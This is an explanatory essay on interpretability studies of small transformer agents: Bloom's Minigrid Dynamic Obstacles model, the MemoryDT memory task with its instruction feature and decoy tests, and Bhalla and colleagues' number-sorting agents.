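Together these require a to be positive and b to lie between −7a and −2.5a. Anywhere in that range, a wall lowers the logit difference more than 3.7 times as much as an obstacle does. In the trained model the factor is about 26. With a one-hot encoding, training could have set the two effects independently.

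The calculation covers only one of the 49 tiles in the agent's view. Bloom found that many other parts of the view also push towards or away from "forward", so the model may be using larger patterns, such as which regions are wall and which are open floor. For example, when there is a wall to the agent's left, the observation can push strongly towards "forward" before any information about the RTG is added.

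Earlier versions of the model had a more obvious defect. They learned to avoid the goal as well as obstacles. If training makes the object weight negative to discourage the agent from entering an obstacle's tile (object number 6), it discourages the agent from entering the goal's tile (number 8) a third more strongly. Bloom solved the problem by sampling the final step of each episode more often. This makes sense because the agent reaches the goal or hits an obstacle only on a final step, so those steps contain most of the evidence that the two call for different actions. Bloom thought a one-hot model would probably not have needed the fix.

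*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that plan, reports trouble with the same integer observations. In one type of model, the transformer layers could not learn from them how a Minigrid room changes. Adding a hidden layer to a fully connected layer solved the problem. A second type of model handled the integers without this change, so the difficulty depends on the rest of the architecture.

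In the comments on the gridworld post, Bloom reported that a "less nasty encoding" had given mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. The comment includes no figures, but it bears on one of the post's key claims, that the encoding has a strong effect. If the results really were similar with the other encoding, the division of work between the heads probably does not depend on the original numbering, although the weights 0.27 and −0.742 clearly do.

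### How head 1 stops the agent

Since the direct path barely responds to an obstacle, another component must stop the agent when the RTG is high. Bloom traced this behavior to head 1 and explained it using the head's QK and OV circuits.

Apart from the time embedding, the RTG token is the requested return multiplied by a fixed vector. That vector's dot product with the forward-minus-right direction is about 1.13, so the token's dot product is about +1.0 at an RTG of 0.9, which favours "forward", and about −1.1 at an RTG of −1, which favours "right". The token is nearly neutral between "right" and "left", where the vector's dot product is −0.16. The token affects the action only after an attention head moves this information to the observation's position.

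In Bloom's reading of the QK circuit, anything other than empty floor directly ahead lowers head 1's attention to the RTG token and so raises its attention to the observation. The OV circuit then lowers the "forward" logit if the tile ahead has a high object number. An obstacle therefore adds a push against "forward" and removes most of the push towards it that the head would have copied from the RTG. The MLP amplifies the result. Without this amplification, head 1 might not outweigh the observation embedding, which usually pushes strongly towards "forward" when no wall is ahead.

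Some invented numbers show how this could work. Let R be the RTG, α the head's attention to the RTG token, and n the object number of the tile ahead. Suppose that the head copies the RTG's push unchanged, and that full attention to the observation lowers the logit difference by n. The head then contributes

1.13αR − (1 − α)n.

At an RTG of 0.9 with empty floor ahead, an α of 0.88 gives about +0.8. With an obstacle ahead, an α of 0.12 gives about −5. The assumption that the head copies the push unchanged is generous, because Bloom's figure of 1.13 describes the embedding itself. The head multiplies that embedding by its own value and output matrices, which could shrink or even reverse the push.

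At an RTG of −1 the model walks into obstacles, so head 1 must become less effective. This could happen through the head's key for the RTG token. The head computes that key from the same embedding, so the part that depends on the RTG changes sign when the RTG does. If an obstacle lowers attention to the RTG token at 0.9, it should raise it at −1. In the invented example, α would rise from 0.12 at an RTG of 0.9 to 0.5 at 0 and 0.9 at −1, and the head's contribution would weaken from about −5 to −3 and then −1.6. This would fit Bloom's finding that head 1 prevents collisions at an RTG of 0 or more but doesn't encourage them at −1. On this account, the agent hits obstacles at −1 because head 1 no longer suppresses its general tendency to go forward strongly enough.

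The account of head 1 is more convincing for why the agent stops for obstacles than for why it doesn't stop for the goal. According to Bloom, the goal also shifts head 1's attention to the observation, and because its object number is 8, it should lower the "forward" logit even more than an obstacle does. Yet at 0.9 the model walks into the goal. The direct path favours the goal over an obstacle by 1.28, and the colour channel gives the head another way to tell them apart, but Bloom does not work out whether these differences are large enough to explain this.

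### Removing one component at a time

The evidence that particular components matter comes from ablation. Bloom replaced the output of each head and of the MLP with its average. Replacing the outputs with zeros gave similar results. The post illustrates each ablation with one situation.

| Component removed | Situation | Probability of "forward" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | RTG −1, goal ahead, approached from above | about 0 | 0.48 |
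| Head 1 | RTG 0.9, obstacle ahead | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | RTG −1, goal ahead, approached from the left | about 0 | 0.88 |

Without head 1, the agent walks into the obstacle in front of it nine times out of ten, whereas before it almost never did. Removing head 0 has a weaker effect. The agent no longer strongly avoids the goal, but it doesn't strongly prefer it either, since the remaining probability divides almost evenly between "right" (0.24) and "left" (0.28).

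Both heads hold the agent back under certain conditions, and neither pushes it forward. Head 0 keeps the agent out of the goal at RTGs of −1 and 0 but doesn't push it in at a high RTG. Head 1 keeps it away from obstacles at RTGs of 0 and above but doesn't push it into them at −1. The observation embedding supplies a general push forward and handles walls by itself. Together, these effects produce the four cells that no additive policy can. With a high RTG and a goal ahead, or an RTG of −1 and an obstacle ahead, the heads' suppression is too weak to stop the agent, so it moves forward. In the other two cells, one of the heads stops it.

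To count as localised, a rule must also depend on a component that other behaviour doesn't need. The evidence for this is thinner. Bloom found that both heads and the MLP seem to contribute to following the walls clockwise. The MLP also amplifies both heads. Removing either head weakened the MLP's own push towards "right", so part of each head's effect reaches the action through the MLP. Obstacle avoidance in head 1 comes closest to meeting the definition. Even setting aside the general objections to ablation, confirming that it does would require removing head 1 in many states from every cell of the table and showing that behaviour in the other cells hardly changes.

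### The goal from above and the goal from the left

At an RTG of −1, the model avoids the goal from either direction but depends on different components for each. When the agent approaches from above, removing head 0 makes it enter the goal about half the time. When the agent approaches from the left, head 0 doesn't provide the same inhibition, but removing the MLP lets the agent enter.

The table has a single cell for "RTG −1, goal ahead", and the tile ahead has the same two numbers, 8 and 1, whether the agent reaches the goal from above or from the left. The surroundings differ. Since the agent can reach the goal from those two directions, the goal must be in the bottom right corner. The observation shows the room from the agent's viewpoint, so an agent coming down the right-hand wall has that wall on its left, while an agent coming along the bottom wall has that wall on its right. Apart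 from the moving obstacles, the two views are close to mirror images near the goal.

The model may have learned two narrower rules, one for a goal with a wall on the left and one for a goal with a wall on the right. Bloom suspects that most routes in the training data followed the walls clockwise. An agent on such a route reaches the bottom right corner from above, so approaches from the left would have been rarer, and the model may have learned to handle them separately. The true f would then be finer than "the object ahead", and the table would need more cells to describe the mechanism than to describe the behaviour.

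It is also possible that both components contribute in both cases and that ablation exaggerates the difference. Suppose the contributions to forward-minus-right are as follows, and treat the MLP's contribution as fixed when head 0 is missing:

| Approach | Observation | Head 0 | MLP | Total | Without head 0 | Without MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above | +2 | −3 | −1.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
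| From the left | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

Removing head 0 reverses the preference only from above, and removing the MLP reverses it only from the left. Judging by which ablation changes the action, an experimenter would attribute the behaviour to head 0 in the first case and to the MLP in the second. But both components push against "forward" in both cases, so there could still be a single rule with unevenly weighted parts.

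The forward-minus-right logit difference measures a slightly different preference depending on where the agent is. Turning right leaves it facing open floor when it is moving down the wall, but facing the wall when it is moving along the bottom.

Under either reading, this model localises at best two specific rules, not the general rule "avoid the goal when the RTG is −1". The experiment can't show which reading is correct, because the goal never leaves its corner and the features of the corner always occur together. Bloom noted that the walls are always next to one another and the goal always has the same position and colour, so the model can recognise a situation in many ways besides the obvious one. Bloom connected this to the "diversity hypothesis" from *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier analysis of an agent that acts on images. The hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to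 arise if and only if the training data are varied enough.

Bloom planned to design rooms in which the goal moves and the colours change. A goal in the middle of the floor would distinguish between the explanations fairly well. If the model has one rule about the object ahead, it should learn to avoid that goal using the same components whichever side it approaches from.

### How much weight the result can bear

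Bloom described the analysis as a proof of concept and practice, and did not consider any of it rigorous evidence. It used only linear attribution and included no systematic search for counterexamples. Bloom acknowledged that playing the game and watching the display might have missed some, and published the interactive app partly so that other people could look for them. Bloom listed activation patching and causal scrubbing, a stricter test of a proposed mechanism, as future work.

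Bloom's choice of model also limits what the result shows. Bloom adjusted the training settings to make the model as interpretable as possible, and kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, hoping that weight decay would favour a general solution over a memorised one. There was some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable. An ordinary training run might have stopped at that earlier point and produced a model that behaved much the same but lacked the neat division between heads. The result shows that a small policy can be organised in this way, but it is a poor guide to how often policies are. Bloom suspected that many capable models lack tidy abstractions.

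The ablations surprised at least one reader, who already believed that reinforcement learning produces behaviours that switch on in particular contexts but had not expected them to be so clearly localised. Bloom had not expected this either, and suggested measuring the degree of localisation with something like excluded loss, the loss that remains after removing a particular mechanism's contribution to the output. Bloom also saw no strong reason to expect the pattern in larger models, and wanted to see it in a harder task, with a bigger network and a longer context, before trying to explain it.

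Research on a Minecraft agent supports that caution. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) examines VPT, a much larger transformer from OpenAI that learned to play from recordings. It describes an earlier experiment by Joseph and colleagues (2023), who replaced each attention head's output with its average. One head in the first layer had a significant effect on the logits for attacking, yet the agent completed its task just as well without it. The 2024 work then set 8,192 individual head outputs to zero, and the most influential ones in the first layer again belonged to that head. They had no effect when the agent was certain whether to attack, and a larger effect when it was undecided. In the gridworld, by contrast, removing head 1 turned a near-certain refusal into a near-certain collision.

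Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the gridworld ablations. Bloom's follow-up from May 2023, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, studied a different task and a larger model with a one-hot encoding. It found a similar pattern of calibration and still listed "adding rigour" as future work. The closest later work is a toolkit by Sadhumitha S., *DT-Circuits* (2026), which trains decision transformers on Minigrid tasks from PPO recordings and provides ablation, activation patching and automated circuit search. Its documentation reports no attempt to repeat the 2023 experiments, although a one-layer model with two heads would be an easy place to start.

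## A three-layer model that must remember an object

In Minigrid's *Memory* task, the right action depends on something the agent can no longer see, whereas in *Dynamic Obstacles* the current view is nearly enough to choose a good action. According to the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page, the agent starts in a small room containing an object and walks down a narrow hallway to a split with an object at each end. It has to go to the one that matches the first object. Faster success earns more reward, as in *Dynamic Obstacles*, and choosing the wrong object or running out of time earns 0.

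Bloom trained a decision transformer called MemoryDT on this task and described its behaviour in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. Five months later, Bloom and Bailey (2023) showed how the network represents the object it has to remember in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*. Their evidence for this part of the mechanism is stronger than any from the *Dynamic Obstacles* model, but most of the rest of the mechanism is unknown.

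### A table with four rows

Only two facts change between episodes. The starting object is a key or a ball, and the key at the split is on the left or the right, with a ball on the other side. The best route is to walk forward four times, turn towards the matching object and walk forward again. Let A be 1 if the starting object is a key, and let B be 1 if the key at the split is on the right. Bloom and Bailey point out that the agent should turn left if A XOR B is true, meaning exactly one of A and B is 1, and right otherwise.

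| Starting object | Objects at the split (left, right) | A | B | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | key, ball | 1 | 0 | left |
| key | ball, key | 1 | 1 | right |
| ball | ball, key | 0 | 1 | left |
| ball | key, ball | 0 | 0 | right |

On this route, the agent sees the starting object only in the first observation, but it can see the objects at the split from the start. An agent that retained nothing from the first observation would choose correctly only half the time. XOR is also useful for experiments because changing either A or B always changes the correct turn.

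An RTG of 0 requests failure, so the agent should then turn the other way, which doubles the table to eight cells. This larger table demands more of a network than the one for *Dynamic Obstacles*. Let D be the logit of "left" minus the logit of "right". Let a be +1 for a key at the start and −1 for a ball, let b be +1 if the key at the split is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let r be +1 for a high RTG and −1 for an RTG of 0. The agent should turn left when the product abr is +1 and right when it is −1, so abr·D must be positive in all eight cells. Now suppose that the network only ever combines these facts in pairs, so that

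D = g(a, b) + h(a, r) + k(b, r).

In the sum of abr·D over the eight cells, each value of g(a, b) appears once with r = +1 and once with r = −1, so the two terms cancel. The terms from h and k cancel in the same way, and the sum is zero. Eight positive numbers cannot add up to zero, so abr·D cannot be positive in every cell. All three facts therefore have to interact somewhere in the network, and anyone who claims to have located the table has to show where that happens.

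### Training on careful and careless episodes

To make the recordings, Bloom used PPO to train a recurrent network until it solved the task reliably, then sampled 24,000 episodes from it. A third of the episodes used the normal temperature of 1, and the rest used a temperature of 5. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so an action whose logit is 5 higher than another's is about 148 times as likely at temperature 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 5. The episodes sampled at temperature 5 therefore include wrong turns, some of which the agent recovers from, and many pointless actions, since Minigrid also has "pick up", "drop", "toggle" and "done".

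MemoryDT has three layers with eight attention heads each, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and over a million parameters. It uses layer normalisation, though Bloom would have preferred not to. Its context of 26 tokens covers nine timesteps of RTG, observation and action, minus the last action, which the model has to predict. An agent that has just reached the split has made only five observations, so padding fills the first four timesteps. The first observation is in the fifth slot, S5, and the view from the split is in the ninth, S9.

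At a high RTG, the model walks to the split, turns to the matching object and walks up to it. At an RTG of 0, it goes to the other object. Bloom overrode its moves from the keyboard and found that once the agent has turned, the model almost always goes forward, even if it would have turned the other way. The table therefore applies only to the choice of which way to turn at the split.

Like the earlier model, MemoryDT distinguishes success from failure but not quick success from slow success, so the RTG again works as a switch. Other decision transformers respond to the RTG much less. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several variants on simulated robotics tasks and found large gaps between the returns they requested and the returns the models achieved. In one task, changing the requested return made almost no difference.

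### One direction for key or ball

MemoryDT uses a one-hot encoding instead of the integers that distorted the earlier model. Its observation is a 7 by 7 by 20 array, with 20 entries for each tile's object, colour and state. Each of the 980 entries has its own learned vector of 256 numbers. The embedding of an observation is the sum of the vectors for whatever is present,

O = Σ I(i, j, c) · v(i, j, c),

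where I(i, j, c) is 1 if property c is present at column i and row j, and 0 otherwise. Columns and rows count from 0 at the top left. The agent is always at (3,6), the middle of the bottom row, and at the start of an episode the object to remember is beside it at (2,6).

The object's position in the view changes when the agent moves and turns. After the agent has walked to the split and turned around, the object is at (4,2). If the agent turns partway down the hallway, the object is at (1,5) or (0,5). The encoding doesn't connect these positions, so the network receives a key at (2,6) and a key at (4,2) as unrelated inputs. If the network has a single internal value for "the starting object is a key", training must have produced it.

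Bloom and Bailey looked for such a value in the learned vectors. Reducing all the vectors to a few dimensions with two standard methods showed little, so they calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of key and ball vectors. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They then reordered the grid of similarities so that similar vectors were next to each other.

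Some of the structure reflected which things occur together. Vectors for a key and a ball at the same position tended to point in opposite directions, as one might expect when one rules out the other. A key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2) had similar vectors, and these are the two objects at the split as seen from the start in one of the two layouts. But one cluster contained keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2), and no normal view shows the starting object in more than one of these places. These keys have the same meaning for the task, because each shows that the starting object is a key.

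Bloom and Bailey then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the vectors for keys and balls at (2,6), (0,5), (4,2) and (4,3). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first two components explained 85.12% of the variance, compared with about 29% for eight unrelated vectors of equal length. Another passage in the post implies six vectors instead of eight, which would raise the baseline to 40%. Either comparison somewhat exaggerates the result, since Bloom and Bailey had chosen these vectors because they clustered.

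The first component explained about 60% and separated keys from balls at every position in the group. Bloom and Bailey called it the instruction feature because the starting object indicates where the agent should go. They measured how far the remaining key and ball vectors pointed along it and found the feature, to varying degrees, at many positions where the starting object can appear. It usually had similar strength and opposite sign for keys and balls. The feature is a candidate for f in the lookup equation because the sign of one dot product gives the value "key" or "ball".

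The second component was harder to interpret. It partly distinguished an object in view at the start from one in view when looking back, but the distinction was reversed between keys and balls, and (4,3), also a looking-back position, barely registered. PCA may have missed a real second feature, because it requires each direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, and the network's features need not be perpendicular.

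In the same analysis of the objects at the split, the first two components explained 83.69% of the variance, but one represented the layout seen from the start of the hallway and the other represented it seen from the end. The analysis showed only a faint sign of a general feature for "key on the left". The network had largely merged the different views of the starting object but kept two views of the layout separate, so a table of its internal features would need more than one input for B. Bloom and Bailey did not test the layout features by changing them.

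### Decoys in the first frame

A direction that separates keys from balls may still have no effect on the action. Bloom and Bailey tested whether the instruction feature affects the action by adding objects to the first observation. If a key at (2,6) contributes +1 along this feature, and balls at (0,5) and (4,2) contribute −1 each, then adding one ball should cancel the key, because the embedding is a sum. Adding both should give −1, the same as replacing the key with a ball. The observation with both balls cannot occur in the task, because it contains the real starting object plus two balls at positions where the agent sees the starting object only from elsewhere in the room.

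They used every combination of starting object, layout and RTG (either 0 or 0.892, the highest return an optimal agent can achieve), which gave eight scenarios. For each one they made five versions of the first frame: the original, one with the starting object swapped, one with each decoy alone, and one with both decoys. In every case, the agent then walked forward four times and had to choose between left and right. With D again as the left-minus-right logit difference, the measure of success was

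(D with decoys − D original) ÷ (D swapped − D original).

A value of 0 means the decoys had no effect, and 1 means they had the same effect as actually swapping the object.

Pairs of decoys mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90, with a best score of 0.92. These scores would be hard to get by luck. The decoy positions came from an analysis of the weights, and the model had never encountered such a frame.

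Single decoys were less predictable. About half of them had roughly half the full effect, as expected if the effects add, but others did almost nothing. With a ball at the start, a ball on the left at the split and an RTG of 0, adding a key at (0,5) had 0.43 of the full effect, while adding one at (4,2) had only 0.03.

Part of the explanation is that the decoys did not reverse the feature as strongly as a real swap did, which Bloom and Bailey confirmed by measuring the embedding along the feature's direction. They also found that the relation between the feature and the logit difference was close to a straight line in some scenarios and closer to an S-curve in others. On an S-curve, one decoy can fall just short of the steep part and two can pass it. Bloom and Bailey suggested that the model might use different mechanisms in different scenarios.

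Describing the feature as discretised fits ordinary play, where the starting object is a key or a ball and the feature is clearly positive or clearly negative. A table indexed by these two values has no cell for one key and two balls, but MemoryDT still responds predictably to that combination because the two values come from a continuous sum.

A decoy adds a whole vector, so it might work through something other than the instruction feature. Bloom and Bailey therefore also edited the embedding directly, changing only its component along the feature's direction, and plotted the logit difference against the size of the change. The curves closely resembled those from the decoys, which is good evidence that the decoys worked mainly through the feature. However, they judged the resemblance from the plots and didn't report the effect of equally large changes in random directions. They had also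 included both decoy positions in the PCA that produced the feature. Testing decoys at a position left out of the PCA, such as (1,5), would show whether the feature generalises beyond the vectors that define it.

The experiment also rules out a solution in which the agent's own behaviour encodes the starting object. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, fine-tuned transformers on a version of *Memory* with a context of only three or five past tokens, and the transformers still solved it this way. One strategy was to wait for a time that depended on the object, so that the time embedding indicated which object it was. Another was to turn right and back every two steps, depending on the object, so that recent observations contained the same information. Success at *Memory* therefore does not show that a network retrieves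 the first observation. Bloom and Bailey kept the agent's moves the same in all five versions of a scenario, so only the first observation could have caused the differences they measured.

They also tried the same decoys on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant with a different kind of MLP trained on the same recordings. Using two decoys came closer to the effect of a real swap than it had in the original model, and sometimes exceeded that effect. Single decoys again had uneven effects, including in the scenario with the values 0.43 and 0.03. The two networks are similar, so this is a modest test of generality, but it suggests that the feature comes from the task and the recordings rather than from an accident of one training run.

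### The row where the model turns round

Bloom and Bailey concluded that MemoryDT doesn't implement A XOR B. Reversing the instruction feature usually reverses the preferred turn, but not when the layout is "Key-Ball" and the RTG is 0.892. They left explaining this exception to future work.

Bloom's May 2023 post contains a likely explanation. It describes one exception to the model's routine, at an RTG of about 0.9, when the starting object is a key and the key at the split is on the left. The correct turn is left, but the model doesn't strongly favor any action. If it always takes its most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the starting object back into view, then turns right a third time and walks to the key. Three right turns leave it facing the same way as one left turn.

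If "Key-Ball" names the left-hand object first, the two posts describe the same layout. With a ball at the start, the agent should turn right, towards the ball. With a key at the start, it should end up going left, but looking back down the hallway also starts with a right turn. The logit difference between left and right therefore can't show whether a right turn is towards the ball or the start of a look back.

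Bloom's figures from this layout fit the explanation. With a key at the start, the logit difference was −0.066, almost exactly balanced. Changing the key to a ball moved it to −8.275, a strong preference for right, without changing its sign. The May post labels these runs as RTG 0, but the label appears to be wrong, because the post reports elsewhere that at RTG 0, with a key at the start, the model turns right 88% of the time in this layout. That rate is incompatible with a difference of −0.066. Turning right is also the successful choice once the starting object is a ball.

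On this reading, the exception is not a failure of memory, because the model behaves very differently in this layout depending on the starting object. Information about that object must therefore reach the decision. The exception counts against the formula A XOR B but not against a table, which can have any entry in any cell. A network that used one general procedure to compare the starting object with the objects at the split would be less likely to behave strangely in exactly one case out of eight.

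The exception does not remove the need for a three-way interaction either. If the network combined the facts only in pairs, the eight values of abr·D would add up to zero. Bloom's runs provide three of them, assuming the RTG labels are swapped: −0.066 for the exception, 8.275 after changing the key to a ball, and 5.096 after changing the RTG. The other five mostly have the right sign, so they cannot bring the total to zero.

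### From the first observation to the decision

Bloom used activation patching to find roughly where information about the starting object goes, changing the object in the first observation and measuring how much of the logit difference each patch restored. The decisive information moved immediately from the first observation (S5) to S9, the position from which the model predicts its turn.

This leaves open where the model compares the starting object with the layout. Both the starting object and the objects at the split are visible in the first observation, so an MLP there could work out the correct side before attention moves the information to the decision position. But if the information moves in the first attention layer, before any MLP has acted, the embedding can supply only a sum of separate facts, and the comparison would have to happen later, at the decision position.

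Bloom also patched the RTG, changing it at every timestep because a mixture of values would never occur in this task. The logit difference moved from −0.066 to −5.096. Patching the output of the MLP in layer 1, the middle layer, restored 0.87 of the difference, but patching the output of the next MLP restored nothing. Bloom found this "weird" and suspected a mistake.

The two numbers may be compatible. The middle MLP could affect the logits directly through the residual stream while the last MLP added nothing that depended on the RTG. The disappearance would be much harder to explain if Bloom had patched the whole residual stream after each layer. Even if the numbers are compatible, the 0.87 result locates the RTG's effect for only one scenario, which has the exceptional layout. It doesn't show that the middle MLP contains the table.

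Attention in the first head of the first layer depends on the RTG as well as on the type of token, so one cannot read a fixed table from the head's output weights. With an RTG of 0.90, observation and action tokens attended to the first observation. With an RTG of 0, observation tokens still did so, but the later action and RTG tokens attended to the RTG token in the seventh slot. Bloom also counted the MLP neurons whose output vectors align with the vector for "left", "right" or "forward", and found more of them, with stronger alignment, in later layers. These neurons could store entries of the table, but Bloom did not test what activates them or what happens without them.

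All the RTG tokens in the context contain the same number, because *Memory* gives no reward until the episode ends. Bloom noted that this repetition makes analysis harder. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model needs only the latest RTG. Successive RTGs differ only by the reward received between them, so the earlier ones add only a record of past rewards. In the standard theory of partly observed environments, past rewards give no information about the current state beyond what past observations and actions provide. The argument has exceptions, such as environments that break this assumption, but in *Memory* all the past rewards are zero anyway.

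Wang and colleagues also built a decision transformer that processes only observations and actions, then uses the latest RTG to rescale and shift the final vector. They compared it with an ordinary decision transformer and with one that ignored every RTG token except the latest. On the number puzzle 2048, with a reward only for reaching the 128 tile, all three scored 0.93. On nine robotics datasets, ignoring the older RTG tokens changed the score by at most 1.5 points, while the new design raised it by 0.5 to 31.1 points.

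A version of MemoryDT with this design would be easier to analyze, because its attention patterns could not depend on the RTG, and the RTG could enter the table only at the end. In MemoryDT itself, an experimenter has to change every copy of the RTG at once, and the attention to the seventh slot suggests that the network does not use them all in the same way.

Bloom and Bailey planned to explain how circuits use the instruction feature, how the RTG affects those circuits, and why the preferred turn sometimes fails to reverse. They also mentioned unpublished signs that the model detects discrete ranges of RTG, which would supply the table's other index. They did not publish a full circuit. In a later progress report on Manifund, a research-funding website, Bloom wrote that attempts to find circuits had produced several negative results before the October post. Bloom attributed these partly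 to mistaken expectations about how the network would use its spare capacity, and partly to "distributed processing", which made the circuits hard to map. Bloom then moved to training sparse autoencoders on language models.

The work on MemoryDT provides good evidence for one input to a lookup rule, but very little evidence about where the rule is implemented. Bloom and Bailey identified the direction that represents the starting object and showed that changing it changes the turn. They did not establish which of the 24 heads carry this information to the decision, or which components combine it with the layout and the RTG.

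## A transformer trained by trial and error to sort numbers

The sorting agents that Bhalla and colleagues described in October 2025 are much simpler than MemoryDT. Each of the 475 agents has one attention head and no MLP. Bhalla and colleagues proposed one mechanism for all of them and measured how closely the agents followed it. In this mechanism, the agent places the numbers on a continuous scale and makes the swap where the drop on that scale is largest, rather than using a lookup rule. The mechanism is short enough to work through by hand.

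### The task

An agent sees the numbers 1 to 6, or 1 to 8, in random order and has to sort them by swapping. It receives a reward of 1 for the swap that completes the sort and −0.001 for any other swap, and the episode ends after 1,000 swaps if the agent hasn't finished. The network receives the numbers as tokens with no built-in order, so it has to learn from the rewards that 5 belongs after 4. The input has no instruction token, and the agent doesn't need to remember earlier steps.

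Any sequence of swaps that sorts the numbers earns the agent the final reward, but training somewhat favors shorter sequences. It discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward that arrives 20 swaps later is worth 18% less.

A table with one score for each order and each possible swap would have the following size.

| Numbers | Possible orders | Possible swaps | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 5 | 3,600 |
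| 8 | 40,320 | 7 | 282,240 |

Bhalla and colleagues varied the embedding dimension, or width, from 2 to 128. A network of this design has roughly 250 weights at a width of 6, too few to store the smaller table's 3,600 separate entries. At a width of 128 it has nearly 68,000, so size alone doesn't rule out that table. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule it out either, because the agents practise on the same orders they are tested on. A million training steps amount to almost 1,400 for each order of six numbers.

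### From attention weights to a swap

No position can attend to later ones, so only the last row of the attention matrix, which holds the last position's weights, covers the whole sequence.

A short calculation shows why the order of the numbers has to affect these weights. Let Aⱼ be the weight on position j, and π(j) the number there. In the standard design, the network adds a vector for the number to a vector for the position. Leaving aside normalisation and terms that depend only on the last token, the logit for swapping positions i and i + 1 is

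ℓ(i) = Σⱼ Aⱼ · [ N(π(j), i) + P(j, i) ],

where N is the effect of the number and P the effect of the position. If all the weights were equal, this sum would be the same for every order, because every order contains the same numbers and the same positions. Likewise, if 4 and 5 always received equal weights, exchanging them would not change the sum. An accurate agent therefore has to give different numbers different weights.

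Bhalla and colleagues found that the weights tend to follow rank, with the lowest weight on 1 and the highest on the largest number. They propose that the rest of the network then calculates the differences between neighbouring weights. The simplest way to do this is to set N to zero, P(i, i) to 1, P(i + 1, i) to −1 and every other P to zero, which gives

ℓ(i) = Aᵢ − Aᵢ₊₁.

The preferred swap is then the one with the largest drop from left to right. If the weights follow rank exactly, that pair is always in the wrong order, so the swap is correct.

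Suppose the numbers 1 to 6 have weights of 0.02, 0.10, 0.13, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and start in the order 2 5 1 6 4 3. The rule works as follows.

| Order | Change in weight at each of the five pairs | Numbers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 1 6 4 3 | +0.15, −0.23, +0.28, −0.10, −0.07 | 5 and 1 |
| 2 1 5 6 4 3 | −0.08, +0.23, +0.05, −0.10, −0.07 | 6 and 4 |
| 2 1 5 4 6 3 | −0.08, +0.23, −0.05, +0.10, −0.17 | 6 and 3 |
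| 2 1 5 4 3 6 | −0.08, +0.23, −0.05, −0.07, +0.17 | 2 and 1 |
| 1 2 5 4 3 6 | +0.08, +0.15, −0.05, −0.07, +0.17 | 4 and 3 |
| 1 2 5 3 4 6 | +0.08, +0.15, −0.12, +0.07, +0.10 | 5 and 3 |
| 1 2 3 5 4 6 | +0.08, +0.03, +0.12, −0.05, +0.10 | 5 and 4 |

The numbers are now in order. In the first row, the largest gap, counting both rises and drops, is the rise of 0.28 from 1 to 6. Swapping those two would be a mistake, so "largest gap" in the proposed rule has to mean the largest drop. The example keeps the weights fixed for simplicity. In a trained agent, they can change after every swap because they depend on each number's position and on which number comes last.

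### How closely the agents follow the rule

Bhalla and colleagues counted a swap as correct if it exchanged two neighbours that were in the wrong order. Random swaps would score about 50%. Agents sorting six numbers averaged 96.7% after a million training steps and 95.5% after ten million. Those sorting eight averaged 74.3% after two million steps and 90.7% after ten million. Among agents with a width above 16, 99.2% of those sorting six numbers were perfect, compared with 37.4% of those sorting eight. The agents sorting eight numbers tended either to sort almost perfectly or to get stuck at a much lower accuracy.

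Bhalla and colleagues measured the scale by counting the pairs of numbers whose weights were in the right order. The share of correct pairs levelled out at 87% for six numbers in wide enough networks, or about 13 of the 15 pairs. For accurate agents with eight numbers it was 78%, or about 22 of 28, though the caption to their plot gives over 80% for both lengths. Chance is 50%, and the inaccurate agents with eight numbers reached 57%. The measure may slightly understate the result, because a perfectly reversed scale would be just as useful but would score zero.

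Accurate agents chose the largest gap 76.2% of the time with six numbers and 76.8% with eight. They chose one of the two largest 94.0% and 92.5% of the time. An accurate agent often has few correct swaps to choose from, so we compare these figures with a baseline agent that has a perfect scale but picks at random among the pairs in the wrong order. With k such pairs, it picks the largest drop with probability 1/k. Averaging over all unsorted orders gives the baseline in the right-hand column.

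| Numbers | Match | Agents | Random correct swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | largest gap | 76.2% | 44.9% |
| 6 | one of the two largest | 94.0% | 82.0% |
| 8 | largest gap | 76.8% | 30.8% |
| 8 | one of the two largest | 92.5% | 60.9% |

The 94.0% figure is less impressive than it looks, because half of the unsorted orders of six numbers have at most two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. The best evidence for the rule is the 76.8% with eight numbers, well over twice the baseline. Agents could have sorted just as accurately by always swapping the leftmost pair in the wrong order, so their preference for large drops is a real finding about how they choose.

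### Why wider networks fit better

With six numbers and ten million training steps, accuracy levels out at a width of about 6, but the order measure and the match with the largest gap keep improving up to a width of about 30. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because spare capacity makes the same mechanism easier to find during training.

For six numbers, the rule needs only roughly six dimensions, one to hold a number's rank and about one more for each of the five differences. This matches the width at which accuracy levels out, but it doesn't explain the improvement up to 30.

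A plausible reason is that the reward depends only on which swap has the highest logit. Once an agent chooses correctly in every order, the reward puts little pressure on training to refine the agent's scale. The initial random vectors for numbers and positions overlap more in a narrow network, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.41 at a width of 6 and about 0.18 at a width of 30. A wider network therefore starts with rank and position more separate, and training can reach full accuracy with less interference between them. Bhalla and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation.

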